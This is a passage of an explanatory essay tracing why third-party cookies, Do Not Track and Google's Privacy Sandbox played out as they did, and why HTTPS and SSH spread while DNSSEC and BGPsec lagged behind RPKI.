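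In the spring of 1997 Dan Jaye, who had defended the advertising networks' use of cookies, proposed a compromise called certified cookies. A company would get a digital certificate stating who it was and how it would use the data it collected, and an independent auditor would check that it kept its word. Users would tell their browsers which purposes they accepted, and the browser would verify each cookie's certificate and accept or reject the cookie based on those choices. Advertisers warmed to the idea as public unease grew. The working group liked it too, but wanted it as an addition to the default block rather than a replacement, and kept it out of the main standard.

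In late May a newspaper reported that Netscape and other companies would propose a privacy standard that would still let marketers target users. The working group's chairman, Masinter (1997), forwarded the report, commenting that marketing "has won over in the cookies battle".

By August the group was repeating the same arguments. Kristol took the privacy rule out of the draft so that the group could settle the technical part, which took until February 1998. When he put the rule back, he was surprised that nobody objected. People on the mailing list had already said that neither Netscape nor Microsoft would adopt the standard, so its opponents may have seen no need to keep fighting it. The IETF's steering group then delayed the standard for more than two years because it wanted stronger guidance on privacy. RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000, five and a half years after the first discussions,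 and the major browser makers largely ignored it.

### Why the browser makers left the cookies on

Kristol was not surprised by their decision. Netscape and Microsoft were giving browsers away to win market share while selling server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted advertising income, and the advertising networks wanted to target people. Neither company was likely to anger paying customers for the sake of people who had paid nothing. Montulli told Kihn (2019), in *Lou Montulli the man who invented the browser cookie*, that Netscape had planned to give away the browser and sell the servers. But many businesses also paid for the browser, and the company came to depend on that money. This slightly complicates Kristol's account, but home users still had little influence as customers.

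Microsoft seems to have given the matter less thought. Michael Wallent, who ran Microsoft's browser work, called using Netscape's cookie system a "no-brainer", according to the history in the Taipei Times. He also said that privacy had not been a central consideration at the time.

In 1996, Montulli decided that Netscape would leave third-party cookies on, although he belonged to the sub-group recommending the opposite and his name would later appear on its standard. AdExchanger's *The Magic Cookie, Longtime Enabler Of Ad Tech, Dies At 30* gives his three reasons for the decision, which he called "agonizing". Users could see in their browsers which companies had set cookies, users could turn cookies off, and without cookies engineers would use fingerprinting instead, which identifies a browser by features such as its settings.

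The first two reasons assume that people know cookies exist and will look for them, but Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers both exchanged cookies without telling the user. The point about fingerprinting is stronger, because a fingerprint leaves nothing on the computer for the user to delete. But in 1996 an advertising network would have had to develop fingerprinting, which was new and less certain to work, while cookies were ready to use.

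Montulli has since described third-party tracking as a problem he missed, but also as "the best possible error". He argued that only a very large and very public company could exploit it, and that such a company could not risk a scandal. He also complained that the new standard required developers to start over. That was a reasonable objection to the new cookie format, but not to blocking third-party cookies by default, since Netscape already had the code to do it.

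### Did users care?

WebSideStory, which measured web traffic, reported in 2001 that users had rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies in more than a billion page views. This could mean that people knew about tracking and didn't mind, but Kristol listed other possible explanations. Users may not have known that cookies existed or that companies could use them for tracking. They may have trusted companies to handle the information carefully, or assumed that the law already prevented misuse. Or they may have given up because their browsers offered no practical way to choose. Refusing all cookies broke most shopping sites, and asking for a warning each time made some sites almost unusable.

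The figure also covers every kind of cookie, including those that kept people logged in, so it is weak evidence of attitudes to advertising networks. In a poll reported by the Taipei Times, 67 percent of Americans named online privacy as their greatest concern. The two numbers are consistent if most people never knew they had a choice, though people also often tell pollsters they care about things they do little about.

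Merriman had predicted almost exactly this behaviour. If browsers had blocked third-party cookies by default from the start, and the same tiny share of people had changed the setting, nearly all of those cookies would have failed. Both sides understood this, which is why they fought over a default that any user could change.

### What decided the outcome

The standard failed partly because it took too long to publish while the web was changing quickly. The sub-group had essentially finished RFC 2109 by July 1996, seven months after it began, but the IETF took another seven months to publish it. During those fourteen months, Microsoft became a serious competitor, online shops invested in software that relied on existing cookies, and advertising networks became common. Fewer businesses would have opposed a standard published in mid-1996. But it would still have needed Netscape's agreement,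 and Montulli, who knew of the draft rule, chose the opposite default that same year.

Nobody could make the browser makers comply. "There's no Internet police going around knocking on doors", Kristol said. Only a government could have required the safer default, and the United States chose to let the industry regulate itself. The FTC held workshops on online privacy in 1996 and 1997. Advertising companies, hoping to avoid legislation, formed the Network Advertising Initiative and drew up principles for their own conduct in talks with the government. Kristol described voluntary compliance across the web as "dismal". The government was stricter with its own websites, and in June 2000 the Clinton administration banned cookies from them unless there was a compelling need.

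Self-regulation had already been tested by then. In 1999 DoubleClick announced that it had bought Abacus Direct, which held purchase records for 88 million catalogue shoppers, and planned to combine some of those records with its data on web users. DoubleClick had earlier promised not to match its data with outside sources, and according to The Dartmouth's *Preserving privacy* (2000), it changed this policy without telling users. After a public outcry and an FTC inquiry, it abandoned the plan, and the FTC dropped the inquiry.

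This partly supports Montulli's view that a large company would fear a scandal. The outcry stopped DoubleClick from attaching names to its records on that scale, but the company kept tracking browsers, and the browser makers kept the default. The outcry also came too late to help the sub-group. When reporters asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no.

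The lack of enforcement probably mattered more than the delay, because it left the decision to companies whose paying customers wanted the cookies. Apple, which never had a large advertising business, blocked third-party cookies in Safari from the beginning, though no law required it. List Apart's *The Hands in the Cookie Jar* recounts how Mozilla shelved a similar plan for Firefox after advertisers protested. In 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies from Chrome.

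In 2011 the IETF replaced RFC 2965 with RFC 6265, which no longer required any particular default. It gives browsers "wide latitude to experiment with third-party cookie policies" (quoted in Veditz, 2020). Merriman had suggested much the same in 1997, when he asked the working group to explain the risk and let each browser's designers decide.

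## Do Not Track and Google's Privacy Sandbox

In 2009, researchers proposed another approach, called Do Not Track. By then, the leading browser makers had been ignoring the IETF's rule on third-party cookies for twelve years. If a user turned Do Not Track on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request, which meant that the user objected to tracking by the website or by an advertising network with material on the page. Firefox offered the setting in January 2011, and by November 2012 Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome had it too.

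Adding the Do Not Track signal was easy because the browser didn't have to block anything. The signal could protect users only if companies that made money from tracking agreed to stop. An article carried by Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, noted that publishers and advertising networks were free to ignore the signal and that most did. Browsers could send it to every website, but nobody showed that this protected anyone.

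### The dispute over what the signal meant

In early 2011 Microsoft asked the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards but cannot enforce them, to standardise the Do Not Track signal. Almost a hundred people attended a workshop at Princeton that April, according to W3C's *Explanatory memorandum*, and W3C then set up a working group to decide what companies should stop doing when they received the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, wanted to exempt targeted advertising and have users control it through the industry's own opt-out system. The working group rejected this plan, as the legal news service Out-Law reported, but could not agree on another.

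In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Google, Yahoo and Adobe argued in the working group that websites should be free to ignore Internet Explorer 10's signal, according to AdExchanger's *Microsoft's 'Do Not Track' Stance Weakens*. The signal was supposed to express the user's choice, and they held that a default expressed only Microsoft's. But a website receiving "DNT: 1" could not tell whether the user or Microsoft had turned it on. The W3C's Ian Jacobs asked AdExchanger, "How do you know you have reason to doubt it?" A company that ignored every signal from Internet Explorer 10 would also ignore people who had chosen the setting themselves.

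EDRi, a European digital rights network, pointed out that the FTC could fine a company that promised to honour the Do Not Track standard and then broke that promise. EDRi thought Microsoft's decision to turn the signal on by default was good for privacy, but that it also gave companies a pretext for ignoring the signal. Yahoo soon announced that it would ignore the signal.

Merriman had argued in 1997 that almost nobody changes a default, and the same reasoning applied to Do Not Track. Advertising companies could afford to honour requests from the few people who went looking for the setting, but doing so for everyone who used Internet Explorer would have cost far more.

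Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in April 2015. AdExchanger's *Do Not Track Death Knell* reports that Microsoft cited the W3C's text, under which a browser should send the signal only when it "reflects a deliberate choice by the user". In January 2019 the W3C closed the working group because it saw too little sign that browser makers, advertising companies or others planned to support the standard (University of Oxford, 2020). Apple removed the setting from Safari a month later. Microsoft's default probably hastened the failure, but most companies had also been ignoring requests that users made deliberately.

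### Browsers that did the blocking themselves

Safari and Firefox protect their users without asking advertisers to cooperate. Safari blocks third-party cookies by default. Firefox gives each outside company a separate set of cookies for every site a person visits, so an advertising network that sets a cookie on a newspaper's site can't read it on a health site. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited thousands of popular websites with Firefox and found seemingly ordinary third-party cookies on only about 2.5 percent of them. Most of those cookies were misclassified, for example because zoom.com and zoom.us were treated as different companies. The safer design therefore works in practice for many millions of people.

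Apple earns most of its money by selling devices. Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Google also pays Apple for the same position in Safari. Apple and Mozilla therefore benefit from advertising, but mainly from search advertising, which Google can match to the words a person has just typed. Neither has a large business placing advertisements on other people's websites.

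Google sells advertising on its search engine and YouTube, and runs some of the main systems for buying and selling ad space on other sites, including DoubleClick, which it bought in 2008. In 2020 it promised to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, but it planned to replace them first with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools it had announced in 2019.

### How the Privacy Sandbox worked

The Privacy Sandbox kept the record of a person's browsing in the browser instead of on advertising companies' servers, and released only limited information from it. Grib and colleagues describe the three main tools Google built for advertisers.

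Topics replaced the profile of a person's interests with a few broad subjects, such as travel or fitness, which Chrome derived from the sites the person had recently visited. When a page requested an advertisement, the browser gave the advertising company some of these subjects without naming the sites behind them. It occasionally substituted a random subject, so the company could not be sure that any given subject was real.

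Protected Audience was for retargeting, which means showing people advertisements for something they have already looked at. Suppose someone looks at a pair of boots in an online shop and leaves without buying them:

1. The shop's advertising company asks the browser to add that person to an interest group for the boots. The browser stores the membership.
2. The person later opens a newspaper's site, which has space for an advertisement.
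3. The browser itself runs an auction among the interest groups it has stored, and the boots win.
4. The browser fetches and displays the advertisement. The companies involved get only restricted reports of the auction.

Attribution Reporting measured whether advertisements led to sales. The browser recorded when someone saw or clicked an advertisement, matched it to a later purchase on the advertiser's site, and reported the match without identifying the person. It also added random noise to the reports. If the noise typically changes a total by ten, an advertiser with 5,000 sales will hardly notice, but one with 15 sales can't tell whether its campaign worked. A setting called epsilon controlled the amount of noise, and companies that tested the tool generally wanted the highest value, which gave the most accurate counts and the least privacy.

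### Safer than what?

Researchers soon found leaks in two of the tools. Grib and colleagues summarise several studies showing that a company could collect the subjects Topics released over time and use them to link a person's visits to different sites, or sometimes to re-identify the person. Other researchers found hidden channels in Protected Audience that let a company extract information about users or build a lasting identifier, which the tool was meant to prevent. Attribution Reporting did better in a formal analysis, which showed that its reports satisfied differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from published results.

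These attacks took effort and some gave only probable matches, whereas a third-party cookie easily gives an advertising company a reliable identifier. The tools were probably an improvement on Chrome as it was, provided the cookies were removed, but they were a step back from Safari and Firefox, which blocked the cookies and offered advertisers no interest profile in their place. In July 2024, the W3C's architecture group raised the question of which baseline to use. In *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed*, Guy, Appelquist and Beeman (2024) called on every browser maker to drop the cookies and said that anyone proposing a replacement should have to prove that it didn't bring tracking back. They also worried that companies would combine the new tools with the old cookies to learn more than either revealed alone.

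The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considered the Privacy Sandbox tools another form of tracking. Its browser extension, Privacy Badger, began opting users out of them (EFF, 2024).

### The competition objection

Advertising companies complained instead that Google, their rival, was going to remove the technology they relied on and replace it with its own. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021 after a complaint from the advocacy group Movement for an Open Web.

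As the CMA (2025) later summarised its reasoning, third-party cookies were the main way for publishers and advertising companies to recognise the same person on different sites. Without them, Google's competitors would have lost that ability while Google kept it, since it can observe people directly when they search or watch YouTube. Advertisers would then have had a reason to move their money to Google. Chrome would also have run auctions in which Google's own advertising business took part, and outsiders could not have checked how it ran them. The CMA also worried that Google might give users little say over how it used their data.

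In February 2022, Google made binding commitments to the CMA to consult its competitors, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit its use of data once the cookies were gone. These commitments ended the investigation without a ruling on whether Google had broken the law, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*.

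### The 2024 trials

The commitments also required tests of how well the tools worked. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes how Google randomly assigned Chrome browsers to groups.

| Group | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox tools | Share of Chrome traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | Available | Not used to choose advertisements | 1% |
| Control 2 | Removed | Removed | 0.25% |
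| Treatment | Removed | Available | 0.75% |
| Treatment, label only | Available, but testers were to ignore them | Available | 7.5% |

Comparing the treatment group with the first control group shows the effect of Google's whole plan, and comparing the treatment group with the second shows how much the tools helped once the cookies were gone. The larger, label-only group gave testers more data, but companies outside the trial could still use cookies to bid against them in that group.

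Google and 23 other businesses submitted results. Ten of the others measured how much publishers earned each time a page displayed an advertisement. All ten found that these earnings fell by about 20 to 50 percent when the tools replaced the cookies, with a median fall of 30 percent. Google measured a fall of 27 percent on Ad Manager, its system for larger publishers, and 15 percent on AdSense, which serves many smaller sites.

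The tools recovered some of the loss, but estimates of how much vary widely. The CMA calculated from Google's data that the tools reduced the loss by 13 percentage points on Ad Manager and 3 on AdSense. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi put the recovery at about 3 percent, after allowing for advertisements that loaded too slowly for anyone to see.

Advertisers may have had less to lose than publishers. Related work by the same academics implied that retargeting on other people's websites produced only 4.4 percent of advertisers' sales and other responses. Replacing cookies with Protected Audience would have reduced that total by about 3.6 percent, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

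Criteo's *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* makes a much more alarming prediction, that publishers would lose an average of 60 percent of their revenue from Chrome. Criteo specialises in retargeting, the kind of advertising that suffered most in the trials. It also asked Google to change the tools, for example by keeping people in interest groups for at least 90 days and letting advertisers combine groups to find "highly targeted audiences". Both changes would have allowed more detailed profiling.

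Criteo's number is not directly comparable with the CMA's 30 percent, because total revenue also falls when publishers sell fewer advertisements. Three unnamed businesses, which may include Criteo, reported falls in total revenue of 43, 58 and 74 percent to the CMA. The CMA gave Criteo's test more weight than most because Criteo had corrected for browsers whose group labels went missing. Criteo's figure is reasonable evidence of what would have happened to its own clients' spending in early 2024, but poor evidence for the whole web.

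All of these losses might have shrunk in a full rollout. Many advertising companies had not yet adapted their systems, so fewer of them bid for space in the treatment group. Google was still improving the tools. Advertisers could also move their budgets to the 99 percent of Chrome traffic that still had cookies, which would have been impossible if Google had removed cookies everywhere. Other problems made the losses look too small. Some companies had trained their bidding systems on old cookie data, and some sellers identified people in other ways and passed on those identifiers as if they were cookies. The CMA treated the results as a measure of unfinished technology at one point in time.

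The trials partly supported the CMA's original worry. In Google's tests of the new measurement tool, Search lost less than 10 percent of its revenue and YouTube lost between 10 and 20 percent. Search would clearly have lost less than most publishers, but YouTube's loss was close to what some other sites could expect. Criteo reported that Google Ad Manager's share of Criteo's spending rose from 23 to 83 percent in the treatment group. That was mostly because few of Google's competitors were ready to run the new auctions, and the CMA doubted that a full rollout would have caused a similar jump.

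### Google changes its mind

In early 2024 Google still expected to start removing the cookies in 2025, if the CMA agreed. On July 22, 2024, the day it published its main test results, Google announced in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (Chavez, 2024) that it would keep them and have Chrome ask people whether to allow them. Chavez, the Google vice president in charge of the project, wrote that removal would require "significant work by many participants" and affect everyone in online advertising. The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group for advertising companies, welcomed the decision. It argued that removing the cookies without an equally good replacement would have seriously threatened competition (NAI, 2024).

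That September, the CMA said the prompt raised competition concerns too. Google dropped the prompt on April 22, 2025. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) cited disagreement among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers, as well as changes in technology and regulation since 2019. Users could still block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings.

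On October 17, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire most of the tools, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting, "in light of their low levels of adoption". Google also retired a feature for hiding users' internet addresses in Chrome's private browsing mode, which it was still promising in April. The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day, although all fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had objected, several because Google could change its mind again. The CMA answered that its concerns had rested on the plan to remove the cookies, and that plan no longer existed.

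Adoption was low by then. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026, accepting cookies where a site asked. Of more than 7,000 outside companies on those sites, 265 had registered with Google to use the restricted tools, but only 50 used any part of the Privacy Sandbox in the first week and 41 in the last. Protected Audience fell from about 8 percent of sites in June to almost none by early August, two months before Google announced its retirement. Ordinary third-party cookies were still on 70 to 75 percent of sites. By January, Google's own DoubleClick had stopped using all the new tools except partitioned cookies, which work much like the separate sets of cookies in Firefox. It used partitioned cookies on only about 12 percent of sites, compared with 55 percent for ordinary cookies.

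This crawl began two months after Google had said for the second time that the cookies would stay, so it cannot show what companies would have done if they had faced a deadline. Earlier studies suggest they would have done more. During the most intensive testing, researchers had found Protected Audience on about 25 percent of sites and Topics on 30 to 40 percent, though their samples differed. Companies also told Google (2024) that the July announcement had affected interest in adopting the tools. Google's decision to keep the cookies was at least partly responsible for the low adoption.

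### Why the cookies stayed

The Privacy Sandbox tools needed publishers, advertisers and the companies between them to change their systems at about the same time, and none of them had much reason to start while third-party cookies still worked. A fixed date for removing the cookies would have solved that problem. Only Google could set one, because it controlled Chrome, and it repeatedly postponed the date before abandoning it.

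The revenue losses explain why publishers and advertising companies wanted it to, but they explain less about Google, whose largest business, search, had the least to lose. Apple and Mozilla had also imposed losses on publishers without offering a replacement for the interest profiles. But Google sold publishers the systems they used to earn that revenue and took a share of it, so it had more reason than Apple or Mozilla to listen to them.

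Restricting third-party cookies would have cost Google money on the advertisements it places on other sites, but it could have helped Search and YouTube by weakening their competitors. Crouse noted in *Google Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies Settings, Lets Users 'Make an Informed Choice'* that when Google dropped the prompt in April 2025, an American court was considering whether to make it sell Chrome. Using the browser to take data away from competitors was therefore probably legally dangerous at that time. The trial may have influenced Google's decision, but this is only a plausible guess because Google did not give it as a reason.

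Regulation probably mattered more than any single estimate of lost revenue, because Google had to satisfy the CMA before it could remove third-party cookies, but no regulator required it to remove them. Every delay or reversal therefore left the less private design in place. The CMA did not ask for this result. In its commitments to the CMA, Google had also agreed to limit its own use of people's data, which could have served both privacy and competition. Those limits would have started when the cookies were removed, so they never took effect.

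## Securing the Internet's protocols

Google's control of Chrome helped preserve third-party cookies, but it also helped spread HTTPS, the safer, encrypted version of the web's protocol. HTTPS hides a page from anyone watching the connection, but not from the website itself. Advertising companies whose material the page loads can also still see the visit, so HTTPS did little to threaten their income.

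Many of the internet's basic protocols date from a time when its users mostly trusted one another, and engineers have since designed secure versions. SSH and HTTPS are now nearly universal in their fields, but DNSSEC and BGPsec are not, despite decades of work on the problems they address.

SSH (Secure Shell), invented in 1994, lets an administrator run commands on a distant computer. The older tools, telnet and rsh, sent passwords unencrypted, so others on the network could read them. An organisation deploys SSH by installing one program on its servers and another on its staff's computers.

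HTTPS encrypts web traffic and lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. The site's operator needs a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular domain name.

DNSSEC protects the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. DNS offers no way to tell a true answer from a forged one, so an attacker who tampers with the reply can send a visitor to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its records, and the level above (.com, in this case) signs the owner's key. The signatures help only if they are checked, usually by the resolver, a server that looks up names for an internet provider's customers.

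BGPsec protects internet routing. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for those addresses, which is called a hijack. Under BGPsec, every network signs an announcement before passing it on, so the next network can check the whole path. Each operator needs keys and routers that can sign and verify announcements.

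### When a protocol can start alone

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives a simple model of why some of these protocols spread. Each organisation *i* has a cost of adopting, *c*ᵢ, and a benefit, *b*ᵢ(*A*), which depends on the set *A* of organisations that have adopted and never falls as *A* grows. Waiting carries no penalty, so an organisation adopts only when *b*ᵢ(*A*) > *c*ᵢ. A protocol can spread without outside help if its adopters can be ordered so that each gains from joining those before it, but adoption never starts if no organisation would gain from adopting first.

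Suppose there are 100 organisations. Adopting a secure protocol costs each of them $10,000 and brings $200 of benefit for every other adopter. If all 100 adopt, each gets $19,800 and comes out $9,800 ahead. But the first to adopt would spend $10,000 and get nothing, and adoption doesn't pay until 51 others have done it.

| Version of the protocol | Cost | Benefit to a lone adopter | Other adopters needed before it pays |
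|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only between adopters | $10,000 | $0 | 51 |
| Comes with a feature useful to anyone | $10,000 | $3,000 | 36 |
| Subsidised | $4,000 | $0 | 21 |
| Subsidised, with the feature | $4,000 | $3,000 | 6 |
| Useful mainly inside one organisation | $10,000 | $11,000 | 0 |

A government could also order 51 of the organisations to adopt the first version, and the other 49 would then follow willingly. The 51 would have reason to object beforehand, though they too would end up better off.

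SSH belongs in the last row, because people mostly use it to reach servers belonging to their own organisation. Administrators feared password theft and could impose SSH on their users, for whom it worked almost exactly like the program it replaced. By the time of Rescorla's talk *The Internet is Too Secure Already* (2003), nearly every Unix system had SSH, and telnet and rsh had almost vanished. IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic, also caught on inside organisations as a way to connect staff to their employer's network, but it hardly spread further.

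Protocols that prove who sent a message face an additional problem. As long as some honest senders don't sign, an unsigned message could be a forgery or could come from one of them. Receivers that accept unsigned messages give up most of the protection, while those that reject them cut off everyone who hasn't adopted the protocol.

SSH spared administrators from obtaining certificates, a requirement that Rescorla blames for holding back both IPsec and encrypted email. The first time a user connects to a server, the program accepts the server's key without verifying it, stores it, and warns the user if the key later changes. An attacker who intercepts that first connection can still impersonate the server. Rescorla recalls that people disliked this approach at first but later thought it clever.

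### From card payments to the whole web

HTTPS had a harder start. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and encryption used a lot of a server's computing power. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, a partial mandate of the kind the model supports. Adoption spread among shops and banks and then stopped. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, when .com alone had 40 million domain names.

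A site that took no payments had little to gain from encryption. Browsers used the unencrypted protocol unless a link specified otherwise, and most people did not notice the difference.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed documents showing that American and British agencies were collecting internet traffic in bulk. This gave news and health sites an obvious reason to use encryption, because what people read there is sensitive. The following year, the IETF declared mass surveillance an attack that its protocols should resist. In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, though it said this affected fewer than 1 percent of searches.

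Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the web server obtains and renews them automatically. They last only 90 days, so renewing them by hand would be tedious. Automation is possible because Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, not who the applicant is.

Chrome then put pressure on websites to switch to HTTPS by labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure". In January 2017 it began labeling those that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

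According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of page loads in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from around 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, and has changed little since. Much of the remainder is traffic to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. On public sites, the 2025 share was about 97 percent for Chrome on Linux, 98 percent on Windows and over 99 percent on Android and Mac.

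These measures overlapped too much to say how much each contributed. The 2015 figure mostly predates Let's Encrypt, so some of the busiest sites must have switched without free certificates. Free, automatic certificates probably mattered more to small sites, which seldom had staff to manage certificates. In the model's terms, Let's Encrypt brought the cost close to zero, while the search ranking and the warnings gave each site a reason to adopt HTTPS regardless of what other sites did.

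The Chrome team left changing the default until last. In 2022 it introduced an optional setting that asks for permission before opening a site without HTTPS, and in October 2025 it announced that it would turn the setting on for everyone a year later. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week. Warning about every unencrypted page in 2015 would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, so a strict default was practical only once nearly all sites had adopted HTTPS.

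### Why few domains use DNSSEC

Ozment and Schechter expected a similar mix of measures to make DNSSEC widespread. The US government was funding free software and planning to require DNSSEC in some of its own agencies. The root, which is the top level of the directory, had signatures by July 2010, and .com had them by March 2011.

According to figures quoted by CircleID, resolvers that check signatures served about 36 percent of users by 2025, but only 7 percent of domains had signatures they could check. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that signed domains accounted for 10.4 percent of lookups at Cloudflare's large public resolver in September 2026. The number of signed domains is still growing, but slowly for a technology this old.

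The standoff in the model is part of the explanation. Signing a domain protects only visitors whose resolvers check signatures, and checking protects a resolver operator's customers only when they visit signed domains. But a domain owner who signed in 2025 could have protected about a third of visitors immediately, and few owners did. Either the protection was worth little to them or signing was more of a burden than it looked.

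There is good evidence that signing a domain could make it harder to reach. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that used paid advertisements to make 529,294 browsers request tiny images from three kinds of domain. The images failed to load 0.78 percent of the time from unsigned domains, 1.01 percent from correctly signed domains, and 2.66 percent from domains with deliberately broken signatures.

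The last figure would have been 100 percent if every resolver had checked signatures. Signing a domain therefore protected roughly 1.7 percent of users and cut off another 0.2 percent. Lian and colleagues describe this as about one user lost for every ten protected, though the ratio calculated from these rates is closer to one for every seven or eight.

Signatures make DNS replies longer. When a reply is too long, the resolver has to switch to another delivery method, which some network equipment handles badly. About 4 percent of lookups for signed domains had to switch, and 6 percent of those failed, compared with 0.7 percent of the rest. Most of the failures were in the Asia-Pacific region.

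Customers of the American provider Comcast, which had been checking signatures since January 2012, had no more trouble with correctly signed domains than with unsigned ones. Comcast's own resolvers caught more than 98 percent of the broken signatures for the customers who used them. This showed that DNSSEC could work well at scale, but a domain owner can't choose which provider its visitors use. The experiment is also 13 years old, so it is weak evidence of how much faulty equipment remains.

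DNSSEC can also fail when a domain owner makes a mistake. A resolver that can't verify a signature withholds the answer, so a domain with a mismanaged key disappears for customers of providers that check signatures but stays visible to everyone else. In *Network Protocols and Their Use* (2019), Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, describes how an error by NASA made its domain unreachable for customers of a major American provider when the provider first switched on DNSSEC checking, at a time of great public interest in a NASA event. The provider had to choose between turning DNSSEC off again and keeping a list of exceptions by hand.

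The protection is also incomplete. The resolver usually sends its result to the user's device over an unprotected connection, where an attacker can alter it. If a signature fails, the device receives only a general error message. More than a third of the time, it then queries another resolver, which may not check signatures.

DNSSEC keys need regular maintenance, while other DNS records need little attention. The operators of some country-code domains have automated part of this work, but the operators of .com and other generic domains need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, before they can do the same. The .com domain has 159.4 million names, 42 percent of all domains, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

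Meanwhile, HTTPS had removed much of the need for DNSSEC. If a forged DNS answer sends a visitor to the wrong server, the browser will normally show a warning, because the attacker has no valid certificate for the name. Huston thinks that certificates were good enough and already in place, and that DNSSEC added too little to displace them. He calls DNSSEC "a complete and utter failure" early in the article, but says at the end that he isn't ready to write it off completely. Some providers seem to be losing interest. A presentation by APNIC (2025) lists networks in Romania, Norway, Portugal and South Africa that were switching off DNSSEC checking.

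A recent change could encourage DNSSEC adoption. Since March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has any, before issuing a certificate. Signing a domain now makes it harder for an impostor to obtain a certificate by forging DNS answers, even if visitors' own providers don't check the signatures. Previously, DNSSEC offered little benefit to a domain owner who adopted it alone.

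### Why routing got a partial measure

Network operators have left BGPsec, which signs the full routing path, "essentially undeployed" because a single network that hasn't adopted it removes the security information for every network further along the path (Servillo, Spadaccino et al., 2026, *Beyond origin validation*).

If half of all networks, chosen at random, used BGPsec, the chance that all four networks on a four-network route used it would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 percent. With 90 percent adoption, only about two-thirds of such routes would have complete signatures. Real adopters would not be scattered at random, and a group of neighbouring networks could protect the routes among themselves, but early adopters would still pay the full cost for protection on few routes.

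Many networks did adopt the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a registry of who may announce which addresses. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network allowed to announce it. Other networks download these records and reject announcements that contradict them. This catches a network that wrongly claims to be the source of a route, but it does not check the rest of the path.

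A network that rejects false route announcements immediately protects its own traffic to any addresses whose rightful holder has published a record. A large carrier that does this also stops false routes from reaching many of the smaller networks that depend on it. Announcements for addresses with no record are still accepted, so no one is cut off for not taking part.

Coverage has grown steadily. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found valid records for 60.3 percent of routes under IPv4, the older and more common address system, in February 2026. That was about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reported that records covered 67.4 percent of all routes by June 29.

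Records can be published quickly when one body does it for many networks. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* shows that coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4 to 81 percent between April and July 2026, after the national registry began publishing records for the country's main providers. One record contained nearly 20,000 authorisations.

Networks have been slower to start rejecting false routes. A study of more than 28,000 networks, cited by Servillo and colleagues, found that 36.2 percent did not check routes at all and only 12.3 percent were fully protected. But many of the largest networks do check, so a route that contradicts the registry rarely reaches more than a third of the internet, according to Kentik's measurements.

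RPKI can cause outages too. A misconfigured record once took North Korea's small internet entirely offline, so the risk of self-inflicted outages can't fully explain why DNSSEC did so much worse. Operators also have more reason to deploy RPKI, because they see routing accidents regularly and have no equivalent of HTTPS to fall back on when traffic doesn't arrive.

The partial measure's success was not obvious in advance. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated networks that adopted a protocol whenever its security benefit exceeded a fixed cost. Either nearly all networks adopted a protocol or almost none did, with a sharp threshold between the two outcomes. Under the attacker model the researchers considered more realistic, full path signing could spread at up to ten times the highest cost at which partial schemes could. Partial schemes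 therefore had to be at least ten times cheaper to compete.

RPKI may well be much cheaper to deploy than BGPsec, since publishing a record requires no change to a router, while BGPsec requires changes to routers all along the path. Servillo and colleagues say that modern routers can handle the cryptography and that the main obstacle is now managing keys and records, especially for small networks with few staff.

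An attack in August 2026 exposed a gap in the protection that the cheaper measure provides. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) reports that the target was Softaculous, which makes software for web hosting companies and used IP addresses belonging to the German host Hetzner.

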